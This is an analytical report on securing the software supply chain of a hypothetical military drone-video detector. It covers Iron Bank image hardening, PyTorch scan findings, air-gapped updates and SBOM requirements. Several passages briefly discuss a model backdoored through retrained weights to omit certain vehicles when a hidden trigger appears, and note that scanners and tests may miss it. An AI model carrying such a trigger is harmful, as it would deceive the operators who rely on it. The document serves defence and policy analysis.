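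If a review raises concerns about a critical library, the contractor can replace it, though replacing easyjson, for example, might mean rewriting working software. Keeping a private copy protects against future malicious changes, but the contractor then has to find and fix the library's accidental flaws itself. For many libraries, it is cheaper to keep using the public version and have an engineer read each change before accepting it.

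## How do military repositories check this software, and does isolation from the internet help?

The Pentagon does some of this checking centrally. The staff of Iron Bank, its repository of container images, examine an image once so that many contractors can build on it. Many military networks have no connection to the internet, which blocks some attacks but slows updates.

### From build instructions to a signed image

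DISA's *Container Hardening Process Guide* (2022), from the agency that runs many of the Pentagon's networks, describes how an image gets into Iron Bank. The staff don't accept finished images. The contractor behind the drone-video detector would submit a Dockerfile, a text file with the instructions for building one. The process then continues as follows:

1. The Dockerfile starts from an approved base image, which supplies the Linux system. Contributors should choose one that Iron Bank's staff have already hardened, meaning that they have removed unneeded software and tightened the settings. For the detector, this could be Iron Bank's own PyTorch image.
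2. The contractor lists every file that the build needs from the internet. Iron Bank's staff read the submission. A machine with internet access then downloads the listed files, verifies their signatures and hashes, and scans them with ClamAV, an antivirus program.
3. A second machine, without internet access, builds the image from those files.
4. At least three scanners examine the result. Anchore and either Prisma or StackRox look for known vulnerabilities, and OpenSCAP also checks the settings against security rules.
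5. The contractor justifies in writing any finding that remains, and reviewers check the justifications.
6. An official rejects the image, approves it outright, approves it with the existing safeguards, or approves it on condition that the contractor deals with the findings within a set number of days.
7. The pipeline signs the approved image, computes its hash, and stores the hash and the public key separately from the image.

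The guide sets no maximum number of flaws. Many minor ones can lead to rejection, and so can a single critical one.

The offline build offers good protection against credential stealers. If the contractor had listed the malicious LiteLLM 1.82.8, its start-up file would have run whenever the build started Python, but it could not have sent Iron Bank's credentials to the attacker. The malware would still have ended up in the finished image. Checking the hash would not have helped either, because the machine would have downloaded exactly the file the contractor had listed.

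ClamAV mainly detects malware that somebody has already analysed. The malicious Ultralytics release downloaded its cryptocurrency miner separately, so on the first day the package itself might have contained nothing ClamAV could detect.

Iron Bank's staff rebuild the image, but not necessarily the software inside it. The guide allows precompiled programs if they are on the download list. PyTorch normally comes as a compiled package, and building an image around it doesn't show whether the package matches PyTorch's source code. The guide requires a separate analysis of application code and libraries before they go into a container, but other documents cover that analysis.

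Updates are largely automatic. The pipeline looks for new releases, downloads them and reruns the same steps, stopping for a manual check if an upgrade brings in a new CVE. A malicious release usually has no CVE number in its first hours. The guide's description of this automation includes no waiting period, but one would be easy to add here.

An approval applies only when the image runs on a compliant platform, which includes a companion container that monitors for unusual behaviour. The container might catch a detector that started mining cryptocurrency, but it would be less likely to catch one that omitted certain vehicles from its results, because the program could do that without opening new files or connections.

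### What the scans of PyTorch found

The scans continue after approval, and new findings appear in public notices. The notices are undated, but Iron Bank's notices for its standard PyTorch image and the version for Nvidia chips were online in early November 2025. Another Iron Bank notice, *chore(findings): finassist/finassist-api*, was online in September 2025 and covers an application that contains PyTorch and whose name suggests financial work.

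| Image | PyTorch version | New findings | Severity | Affected software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, standard | 2.6.0 | 33 | 22 low, 11 medium | binutils (30), pip (2), Python (1) |
| PyTorch for Nvidia chips | 2.6.0 | 12 | 5 low, 7 medium | glib2 (5), systemd (5), pip (2) |
| PyTorch with RAPIDS | 2.6.0 | 1 | 1 critical | None named |
| finassist-api | 2.7.1 | 5 | 2 low, 1 medium, 1 high, 1 critical | pkgconf (2), PyTorch (1), aiohttp (1), none named (1) |

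These counts are higher than the number of separate flaws, because two scanners often report the same flaw and a scanner may report it once for each affected package. Iron Bank's notice for the Nvidia image lists a single systemd flaw five times. The 33 findings in the standard image come from about a dozen flaws, and Iron Bank lists the same 33 again for the arm64 version.

Most of the 33 are in binutils, a set of tools for building compiled programs. A deployed detector may not need these tools, and the guide tells contributors to remove anything that isn't essential.

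The notices also give the estimated probability that attackers will exploit each flaw. The highest figure for the two main PyTorch images is 0.165%, or about one in 600. None of the flaws with a CVE number was on the list of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

Only one of the 51 findings in the table is in PyTorch itself, and it is mild. Chainguard's *CGA-829j-67rf-wcv6* (2026) identifies it as CVE-2025-3730. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1970* (2026), someone with access to the machine could use it to crash PyTorch's ctc_loss function. Developers use that function mainly to train models for speech and handwriting, so the detector would have no reason to call it. The flaw scores 3.3 (low) under one version of the standard severity scale and 4.8 (medium) under the next.

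In both the finassist notice and Iron Bank's notice for RAPIDS, the two "critical" findings are failed checks against security rules, with no package named. Adding up the critical findings would count these failed checks together with flaws that let an attacker take over a computer.

PyTorch 2.6.0 could still have had known flaws even though the notices list no new PyTorch findings in the main images. The notices leave out older findings, which reviewers may already have accepted. In December 2026, Debian listed 34 open vulnerabilities in its own package of version 2.6.0, including 24 with CVE numbers from 2025. Debian's security team considered none of them serious enough for a separate security advisory.

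### An image nine months behind

PyTorch's developers released version 2.6 on 29 January 2025 (PyTorch, 2025). According to their published schedule, they planned to release version 2.9.0 on 15 October and the next small update on 12 November. In early November, Iron Bank's images still used version 2.6, which was three versions behind and more than nine months old. In its notice for the standard image, Iron Bank described 2.6.0 as "EOL" (end of life) and asked the contributor to update if possible.

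A small corrective update would have been the easiest solution, but the developers considered a version 2.6.1 and decided against it, according to PyTorch's *About the Release Announcements category*. Anyone who wanted later fixes had to move to 2.7 or above, where changes to PyTorch could break working software. The contractor would have to repeat at least some of the detector's tests to make sure that it still found the same vehicles with the new version.

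Commercial suppliers have the same difficulty. Chainguard's *CGA-x8fp-392v-4rrm* describes a flaw in the company's build of PyTorch 2.6. The flaw remains because the fix exists only in version 2.10.0, and Chainguard has promised to keep this build's customers on 2.6.

### Chainguard's criticism

*The State of Hardened Container Images Report* (Meyers and Gilbert, 2024) found an average of nearly 110 known vulnerabilities per image in Iron Bank's most downloaded images, eight of them high or critical. Equivalent images from Chainguard typically had none. Meyers and Gilbert did the scans for Chainguard, which sells container images with few known flaws and has publicly criticised Iron Bank.

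They also scanned 24 images from Big Bang, a bundle that military teams use to set up a software development platform. Iron Bank's versions had more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in total, 31 of them rated high or critical. Chainguard's had 16, one of them rated high or critical.

Iron Bank looks better than some common alternatives in the same scans. Popular Debian-based images averaged nearly 280 vulnerabilities. Red Hat's application images averaged 190, or 872 including those Red Hat had decided not to fix. The comparison is rough because the samples differ. Some of Iron Bank's flaws probably come from Red Hat, whose Linux system the guide recommends as a base. Red Hat leaves some less severe flaws unfixed to keep its software stable.

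Chainguard profits if readers find these numbers alarming, and Meyers and Gilbert admit their bias. The company also offers free images in Iron Bank and advertises a paid service that promises to fix critical flaws within seven days and others within 14.

The Air Force, which maintains Iron Bank, does not appear to have answered the criticism publicly. Chainguard has said it wants to work with the Air Force team to improve the repository. Anchore, which makes one of the scanners, reports in its *Case Study* that the team had 1,800 base images to manage and wanted to spend less time on false alarms.

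Research from outside the industry supports the point that container images contain many known flaws. An analysis in the journal GigaScience, as described by InfoQ (2026), found an average of 460 vulnerabilities in scientific images. The researchers blamed the inclusion of entire operating systems and unnecessary packages that were rarely updated, and showed that using smaller images and rebuilding them regularly could reduce the number.

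Chainguard's images don't always stay at zero CVEs either. In November 2026, Chainguard's *pytorch* listed open flaws in the company's PyTorch image, including a high-severity one in the database library SQLite. The company's own chief executive argues in Chainguard's *Well, that escalated quickly* that container security is really about "trusting where software comes from". That better describes the danger from packages such as the malicious LiteLLM releases, which a count of CVEs would have missed.

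### More than 100,000 new vulnerabilities

The number of known vulnerabilities grew quickly in 2026. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVE entries by 13 November. Another count had reached 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck says researchers found most of the new flaws with the help of AI (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*).

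VulnCheck also reports that attackers exploit a steady 1.4% or so of the flaws. The total is growing, so that percentage works out to about 670 exploited flaws for 2025 and about 1,400 for 2026 up to mid-November. This roughly agrees with Google's finding that exploitation had grown by almost 100%, which *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reported in October.

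The percentage needs some caution, and Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerabilities, deliberately does not calculate it. The total has grown partly because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, while the list of exploited flaws has not grown for that reason. That list is also incomplete because many attacks go undetected or unreported. Meyers and Gilbert make this point about an earlier Red Hat analysis, in which attackers were known to have exploited only seven of 1,656 flaws.

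An image can therefore have many more CVEs in 2026 than in 2025 because people have searched it more thoroughly, even if the software hasn't changed. A program may have few CVEs because people rarely study it. The count also gives equal weight to a crash in a function that the detector never calls and a flaw that lets an attacker take over the machine with a video file.

More CVEs mean more justifications for Iron Bank's contributors to write and its reviewers to read. Reviewers who must read hundreds of nearly identical justifications may miss the one that is wrong. Sorting the findings by likelihood of attack would help, but the available lists have gaps. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes an experiment in which VulnCheck set up deliberately vulnerable copies of a medical records program. Attackers began exploiting five flaws within 24 hours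 of the flaws receiving CVE numbers. Almost four weeks later, CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities still contained none of them. Iron Bank's notices get their exploitation data from that list, so they could omit a similar attack on one of its images for weeks.

### What the scanners can't find

A scanner that compares versions with a database can find only flaws that somebody has reported. The second flaw in PyTorch's restricted model loading became public on 27 January 2026, with a severity of 8.8 out of 10 in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026). It affects versions before 2.10.0, so it was already in Iron Bank's images in November 2025, when the scanners reported nothing new in PyTorch. Updating to 2.9.0, the newest release at the time, would not have removed it.

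Even the newest release has known flaws. In December 2026, Debian's most recent PyTorch package, version 2.14.1, had eight newly listed vulnerabilities with no fix yet. Most are in code that reads model files or compiled models.

Developers sometimes fix a flaw without requesting a CVE number, and scanners generally miss such flaws in older versions, as Chainguard has pointed out. Scanners can also miss libraries hidden inside other packages, and they usually don't detect malicious code until somebody reports the release that contains it.

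If an attacker had retrained the detector's YOLO model to ignore one type of vehicle, the change would be in the model's weights. The scanners would have no known version to match, and the settings would be in order. The contractor would have to test the model on images to look for the change, and those tests might still not include the pattern that triggers it.

### Carrying updates into an isolated network

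Computers on a connected network can copy approved images from Iron Bank automatically. If the detector's command post were air-gapped, somebody would have to bring in each update, usually on a removable drive or through a one-way link, a device that lets data into the network but not out.

On the connected side, an administrator collects the image, its signature, its hash and everything else the installation needs. Pip, for example, can save a package and all its dependencies in a folder and later install them from that folder alone. Zarf, an open-source tool that began at the defence software company Defense Unicorns, packs container images into a single archive with the files needed to install them.

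On the isolated side, another administrator checks the signature and hash, copies the image to a local repository, and installs it from there. Staff can also build the image inside the isolated network. DISA calls this ability critical, and it is one reason contributors must list all their downloads in advance. Building the image inside the network protects against tampering with the finished image on its way in, but not against a malicious package on the list.

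Isolation makes some of these checks less reliable because it also delays the information they depend on. After the October 2026 attack on LiteLLM, the maintainers replaced their signing key. An isolated site with only the old key and no news of the attack would accept the malicious image as genuine.

Scanners can also miss new vulnerabilities when their databases are out of date. DISA's guide requires up-to-date vulnerability information before every scan. At the average rate for 2026, a 30-day-old database lacks about 9,500 new CVE entries.

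### What isolation blocks

An air gap works best against attacks that need the internet, such as credential theft or a backdoor that waits for the attacker's instructions.

The wait for the next delivery also works like a cooldown. PyPI's staff removed most of the malicious releases described earlier within a day, so a monthly delivery would probably have contained a clean version. The delay would not have helped if the contractor had built the image during the attack and nobody had warned the administrators before they carried the image in. Isolation would also have kept out CrowdStrike's faulty automatic update, at least until somebody brought it in by hand.

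However, an air gap doesn't stop code that already contains the instructions to alter detections or crash the program on a chosen date. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, even though the control systems there had no internet connection. Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing the operators recorded readings from normal operation. It attacked industrial equipment and did not arrive in a machine-learning package, so its relevance to the detector is an inference, but a map that looked normal while vehicles were missing from it would deceive a military staff in much the same way.

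Removable drives can also introduce malware. In 2008 an infected drive introduced malicious code to a US Central Command network, and the code spread to both classified and unclassified systems, as Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn disclosed two years later. Each software delivery to an isolated network creates another chance of infection, so delivering less often reduces exposure but leaves the network with older software.

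A command post has to accept outside data to be useful, so an air gap would not keep out a malformed file that arrived over a drone's video link.

### How long a fix takes to arrive

Armed forces seldom publish how often they update isolated networks, and the intervals for Maven Smart System and NGC2 are not public. If preparing a fix takes *P* days, including the work at Iron Bank and the contractor's tests, and deliveries enter the network every *T* days, the average total delay is *P* + *T*/2. This is because a fix that becomes ready at a random time waits *T*/2 days on average for the next delivery, and almost *T* days at worst.

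In a hypothetical case where preparation took 20 days, monthly deliveries would give an average delay of 35 days and a maximum of about 50. Deliveries every 90 days would raise the average to 65 days and the maximum to about 110. Installing the update on every machine would add to these delays. Iron Bank's PyTorch images suggest that preparation can take much longer than 20 days. If a contractor waited nine months for a newer PyTorch image, switching from monthly to weekly deliveries would make little difference to the total delay.

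A long delay in delivering fixes is less dangerous on an isolated network than on a public server. The attackers who reached VulnCheck's medical records program within a day came over the internet, so they could not have reached an air-gapped command post. Flaws remain more dangerous in software that handles outside data, such as the video decoder, or the model loader if units receive new models. Administrators with limited time could deliver fixes for those components first.

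They could also carry in an urgent fix without waiting for the next scheduled delivery. That would leave less time for testing, and a bad update could stop the detector working. Installing the fix on one machine first would limit the damage, if the command post had a spare.

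## What do governments require of suppliers of military software?

Governments mostly regulate military software by instructing their own officials, who then put requirements into contracts. A supplier therefore often has no obligation until it signs a contract.

The Pentagon's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) is the broadest instruction, covering the whole Department of War (the Trump administration's preferred name for the Defense Department). The Army already had its own rule, the *Software Bill of Materials Policy* (2024). Congress put several AI security provisions into the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which King & Spalding's *FY 2026 NDAA* (2026) summarises for contractors. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) recommends what an SBOM should contain.

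The Pentagon is also developing an approval process called Software Fast Track. Europe's main new law on software security is the Cyber Resilience Act, but Paulus points out that it exempts products made exclusively for military purposes or for processing classified information.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Since | Machine-learning components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon instruction 8430.01 | All parts of the Pentagon, and suppliers through their contracts | 8 September 2026 | Frameworks and packages; less clear for models |
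| Army SBOM policy | Army programme offices, and suppliers through new contracts | 16 August 2024 | Frameworks and packages; no mention of models |
| Defence authorisation act, fiscal 2026 | The Pentagon; one ban also binds contractors | Became law in December 2025 | Models and AI systems |
| Software Fast Track | No supplier yet, judging by the published documents | Began on 1 June 2025 | Packages, through SBOMs |
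| CISA's minimum elements | Nobody | 29 July 2026 | All software, including AI |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of digital products, except purely military ones | Many duties start in 2027 | Only in products that the act covers |

### The Pentagon's instruction

The instruction requires an accurate SBOM for all software that the Pentagon, or anyone acting for it, develops, buys or operates, including firmware, operating systems and cloud services. The SBOM must list every third-party component and its transitive dependencies. For the drone-video detector, the contractor would have to list urllib3 as well as PyTorch and OpenCV. It would probably also have to list the copies of FFmpeg and libwebp inside OpenCV, which many SBOM generators miss.

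Pentagon organisations must also build software in a way that protects it from tampering and produces attestations. Vance (2026) reports in *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* that they must treat their build pipelines as critical infrastructure, which means authorising, monitoring and protecting them. This rule is sensible because attackers have misused pipelines before, but it doesn't cover the pipeline Ultralytics' developers use to build their public package.

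Before officials accept a third-party component, they have to consider six risks:

- whether anyone will keep maintaining and supporting it
- whether it comes from a trustworthy source
- the security and licences of its own dependencies
- how its developers handle vulnerabilities
- whether users can verify it, for instance through signatures or reproducible builds
- whether an adversary could own, fund, contribute to or control the project

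For any "non-trivial" open-source component, reviewers must also examine who leads the project, who can accept changes, how carefully the developers review them, and the maintainers' track record. They must distinguish projects run by established foundations from those controlled by individuals or small groups. However, the instruction doesn't define "non-trivial", so a busy office could easily decide that a small tool such as XZ Utils doesn't qualify. It also sets no minimum standard, so officials can accept a component with known weaknesses.

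Suppliers must report critical or actively exploited vulnerabilities within a period set by the Pentagon's chief information officer, or risk losing permission to have their software on Pentagon networks. An older Department of Defense instruction, *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2024), requires stricter protection for software on which a mission depends.

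The rules for AI models are less clear. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, quotes a requirement to record the models, versions and significant datasets "used to generate or test software". This clearly covers an AI assistant that helped write the detector's code. A contractor could argue that it doesn't cover the detector's YOLO model, which finds vehicles and doesn't generate or test software. But the requirement's stated purpose, to trace "AI-driven components", suggests that officials may want the YOLO model recorded too.

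Other provisions cover the finished detector. Officials must set performance benchmarks for each AI capability, check that it meets them before deployment, and keep monitoring it in operation. These checks could reveal that a model often misses vehicles, but they might not reveal a hidden trigger.

The instruction does not apply to software that the Pentagon develops with research or prototype funding until that software enters acquisition or operational use. A future prototype like the one in the Army's 2025 memo on NGC2 could therefore be field-tested before these rules applied to it. Pentagon organisations can also request exceptions.

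### The Army's earlier policy

The Army's policy obliges programme offices to require SBOMs in new contracts and extend that requirement to subcontractors at every level. The offices must store the SBOMs and keep checking them for vulnerabilities. The policy took effect in August 2024, but gave headquarters 90 days to write guidance and the offices another 90 days to prepare contract language. If everyone met these deadlines, the language was ready by mid-February 2025.

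The policy covers open-source software, including PyTorch, but not cloud services. Programme offices need an SBOM for off-the-shelf commercial products only if one is commercially available, so a supplier that has never made one has little reason to start. Since September 2026 the Army has also had to follow the Pentagon's instruction, which includes cloud services.

The SBOM policy was more than a year old when Chiulli wrote that the Army could not verify the security of the NGC2 prototype, so having the policy did not prevent unassessed software from getting into the prototype. Public reports don't mention whether the Army had SBOMs for the applications in question or whether the prototype contract required them.

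Individual programmes can require more. Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (2025) reports that companies interested in Golden Dome, the planned US missile defence system, will need component-level lists from their whole supply chain.

A White House memo made software bills of materials optional for civilian agencies in January 2026. The change probably matters little for command software, because the Army's policy remains in force until the Army replaces or withdraws it, and the Pentagon issued its own, broader requirement eight months after the memo.

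### What an SBOM should now contain

In July 2026 CISA replaced the NTIA's 2021 list of minimum contents. The new list has 17 data fields instead of seven:

| About the SBOM | About each component |
|---|---|
| Author | Producer |
| Author's signature (new) | Name |
| Timestamp | Version |
| Name of the data format (new) | Identifiers |
| Version of the data format (new) | Hash value (new) |
| Generation context (new) | Hash algorithm (new) |
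| Name of the tool (new) | Licence (new) |
| Version of the tool (new) | Dependency relationships |
| Version of the SBOM (new) | |

The shortened SBOM for the detector, shown earlier, has only seven of these. It lacks the author, the signature, the generation context, both details of the tool, the SBOM's own version, the producer, both hash fields and the licence.

Some of the additions address known problems. "Generation context" records whether the SBOM was made before, during or after the build, so a buyer can tell whether it came from source code, which tends to make it less accurate. The name and version of the tool that generated the SBOM help explain why two SBOMs for the same product differ. The signature lets a buyer detect later changes to the file.

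CISA also wants SBOM authors to mark unknown information explicitly, so that buyers don't mistake a gap for the absence of a component. Authors can mark only the gaps they know about, and the guidance provides no test for the others, according to TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components*.

CISA's list of minimum elements for a software bill of materials (SBOM) is not legally binding. It may still influence military contracts, because the US National Security Agency and 15 foreign agencies helped write it (Smith, 2026, *CISA Updates SBOM Minimum Elements, Replacing 2021 NTIA Guidance*). Several of those agencies belong to NATO members, including Germany, France and Poland. Suppliers that sell to more than one of these countries would benefit if the countries' armed forces asked for the same fields.

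The 17 fields apply to AI software too, but CISA acknowledges that AI systems may need more. In May 2026, CISA and its G7 partners, including Britain, published separate guidance on SBOMs for AI.

### Banning suppliers and models

Most of the AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 act require the Pentagon to prepare rules. One requires a security policy for AI that addresses tampering with models and includes standards for testing and monitoring. Another requires a security framework, developed with industry and universities, with deadlines and measures of progress. A third creates a team to assess AI models the Pentagon plans to use, including commercial ones. These provisions place few direct duties on the detector's contractor until the Pentagon turns the resulting work into contract terms.

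One provision bars contractors and their subcontractors from using AI on Pentagon contracts if it comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, or from companies that DeepSeek's owner, High Flyer, supports or partly owns. The secretary of defence can grant exceptions case by case. The law firm King & Spalding advises contractors to audit their use of AI because of the ban.

The ban depends on who made a model, whether or not anyone has found a fault in it. It is easy to apply to a model with DeepSeek's name on it. A model that someone else adapted from DeepSeek's published weights would be harder to recognise, so contractors would need good records of where their models came from.

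The defence bill for fiscal 2027 was still before Congress in early December 2026, so it did not yet bind anyone.

A memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth goes further than the DeepSeek ban. It says the Pentagon "will not procure any hardware or software susceptible to adversarial foreign influence" that puts a mission at risk, as quoted in Eclypsium's *New DoD Cyber Supply Chain Security Guidance*. Taken literally, this could exclude much open-source software, since anyone can propose changes to it. The later instruction is more workable because it lists foreign influence as one risk among several.

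The Pentagon also uses "supply-chain risk" as a legal term when it excludes a supplier. Its 2026 designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk concerned the company's influence over its own AI models, not compromised software packages.

Germany's armed forces, the Bundeswehr, lack a comparable procedure. Paulus writes that procurement officials cannot reject a supplier they distrust outright if its product meets every formal requirement. They often have to rewrite the requirements so that the supplier can't meet them, which is inefficient and legally doubtful. She recommends changing the law so that officials can exclude such suppliers openly.

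### Software Fast Track

The Department of Defense's *Software Fast Track Initiative* (2025) describes the existing procurement process as slow and outdated, with "little to no supply chain visibility". Katie Arrington, then the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, started Software Fast Track with a memo in April 2025. Her office had 90 days to plan security requirements, ways to verify them, secure channels for sharing information, and government-led decisions about risk. AFCEA's *SWFT Initiative Makes Progress, Collects Information From Industry* gives 1 June as the official start.

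Carpenter, in *DoD CIO's Software Fast Track (SWFT) Initiative*, a set of Pentagon slides, outlines the process:

1. The Pentagon tells suppliers how it will assess their software.
2. A supplier submits its evidence.
3. An outside assessor examines the evidence.
4. The Pentagon decides whether to approve the software.
5. Automated monitoring continues after approval.

The assessor considers 12 risk factors, including the company's cybersecurity and finances, according to DevX. The Pentagon also wants two SBOMs for each product, one from the supplier and one from an assessor. Arrington said that AI would compare the two and that staff would investigate any differences.

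With a second SBOM, the Pentagon doesn't have to rely on the supplier's alone. But SBOM generators rarely agree, so comparing the two could produce hundreds of harmless differences unless both parties examined the same finished image with similar tools.

The Pentagon asked companies for their views and received 420 responses, which it analysed partly with generative AI. The Department of War's *SWFT RFI Combined Summary* reports that 90% of companies said they would provide an SBOM. But the question was ambiguous, and only 68% of those companies, or about 61% of all the companies, clearly meant an SBOM for their own software. The share among all suppliers may be lower still, because companies that dislike SBOMs were probably less likely to respond.

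Some of the companies that declined said they worried about revealing what their software contains. Others said the work was excessive or that their products changed too quickly to track. Even willing companies reported that their own suppliers gave them incomplete information. The detector's contractor would have the same problem, because it can't force a volunteer who maintains a small library to fill in a form.

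Many companies also wanted to know what evidence the Pentagon would accept and whether they could vouch for themselves. Some warned that the cost of tools, training and outside assessments could drive small businesses out of the defence market. A third of the respondents had only internal security audits, so an outside assessment would be new to them.

A few AI companies doubted that the secure-development standard the Pentagon was considering suited their products. The summary notes that this may be only a perception, because the companies gave little detail. The companies have a point about models at least. A standard for writing code can help protect the program around a YOLO model, but reviewing code doesn't reveal what the model has learned. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) explains that a human auditor can't judge a model's safety by reading it,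 because its behaviour depends on numbers set during training.

The Pentagon published the summary in December 2025 and said the document did not determine the final plan. GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon SWFT Responses Back Shift to Continuous Software Authorization* later reported that the 90-day project was becoming a permanent system. It also described a shortage of outside assessors with both the technical skills and the security clearances to examine classified software. The Pentagon does not appear to have published final requirements for suppliers.

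### Speed against review

Faster approval can improve security, because delays like those with Iron Bank's PyTorch images keep software with old flaws in use. Under the September 2026 instruction, officials who authorise software must accept standard evidence from an earlier assessment instead of repeating the work. If one office had already examined the detector, a second office could install it sooner.

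However, the second office would also inherit the first one's mistakes. In LinuxInsider, Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo questions whether the Pentagon can build the expertise for continuous, centralised risk assessment. If it can't, many command posts could depend on the decisions of a few overworked assessors.

The C4ISRNET opinion piece *The Pentagon must balance speed with safety as it modernizes software* (2025) argues that SBOMs and reports of known weaknesses save time by reducing repeated testing and speeding up incident response. The National Academies likewise prefer evidence that a computer can verify to documents that people have to read. Automated checking suits known vulnerabilities better than sabotage, which an engineer may have to find by reading the code. It would help most if the Pentagon used the time saved to have engineers review the code of its most important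 command software.

Tougher requirements also fail if suppliers can't meet them. The Pentagon halted the next phase of its cybersecurity compliance programme for contractors, and Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* attributes this partly to businesses' difficulties with the existing standards.

### Europe's gap and Paulus's proposals

The Cyber Resilience Act could help armed forces indirectly. It requires manufacturers to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. From 2027, they must also check whether the open-source components in their products still have active maintainers, and replace or maintain the abandoned ones. An armed force that bought image-recognition software from the civilian market would benefit from this work, though it might still have to ask for the SBOM in its contract. If a contractor developed such software only for the military,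 the act would not cover it, even if every package in it came from PyPI.

Paulus wants Germany to fill this gap through contracts. She wrote in November 2025 that the Bundeswehr's procurement process did not take software supply-chain risk into account. The Bundeswehr has a document on software engineering for suppliers, but it is classified, so outsiders can't tell what it requires.

She proposes six requirements for suppliers. Among other things, they should fix exploitable flaws in their components, secure their builds, sign their code and provide SBOMs that eventually cover every level of dependency. They should also tell the Bundeswehr, in a machine-readable format, when they will stop maintaining a product. Staff now have to look for these notices on suppliers' websites when they have time.

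Paulus would phase these requirements in slowly, because many suppliers don't yet meet them, and would consider easier terms for small companies and open-source projects, some of which might otherwise abandon their software. Losing that software would be a real problem, but easier terms for small projects would also leave weak points that attackers can look for. The Bundeswehr could reduce this risk by paying for security work on the small libraries it depends on most, as Paulus also suggests.

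She also wants legislators to consider making suppliers liable for harm from defective military software. The Bundeswehr can claim damages mainly when a supplier breaks its contract, causes harm deliberately or is grossly negligent. The EU's 2024 product liability directive doesn't help, because only individuals can claim under it.

Paulus reported that no armed force had yet published comprehensive guidelines on software supply-chain risk. The Pentagon's 2026 instruction now covers much of what such guidelines would include. The Bundeswehr exchanges information about vulnerabilities with other NATO members, which helps it respond to flaws but doesn't oblige suppliers to do anything.

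### Who should hold the lists?

An SBOM of the detector would help an attacker as well as the armed force, because it would show which packages to compromise and which known flaws remained in the installed versions. The Pentagon's instruction therefore classes SBOMs for specifically military software as controlled information, which staff must protect even though it isn't secret. The instruction also encourages staff to share SBOMs for reuse across the department.

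Hiding which libraries a system uses offers limited protection. A capable attacker could guess that a vision system contains PyTorch and OpenCV, and somebody who compromises a popular package doesn't need to know who will install it. Exact versions are more sensitive, because they can save an attacker weeks of trial and error against a particular system. It makes sense to keep them from the public, but the administrators who maintain the detector need them to find and fix flaws.

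The Pentagon and Paulus differ on where to store software bills of materials (SBOMs). Through Software Fast Track, the Pentagon is considering a clearinghouse for SBOM data, which would let staff search every product at once if a flaw like Log4Shell appeared. Paulus advises against a central register of the Bundeswehr's software because an attacker could compromise it. She would have each unit keep its own inventory in a common format. The US Army's policy is closer to her approach because it lets each programme office choose where to store its SBOMs.

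An intruder who broke into a clearinghouse could learn the weaknesses of many command systems at once. An intruder who could edit the records might do more harm by deleting a vulnerable package from the records, so that the next search missed it. Separate inventories limit both dangers, but a search then depends on every unit answering quickly and keeping its records up to date.

A compromise would be to leave the full SBOMs with the units and have a central office ask every unit whether it has, for example, a particular version of Ultralytics. The units would report only matches. The office would still accumulate sensitive answers over time, but a thief would find far less there than in a complete collection of SBOMs.
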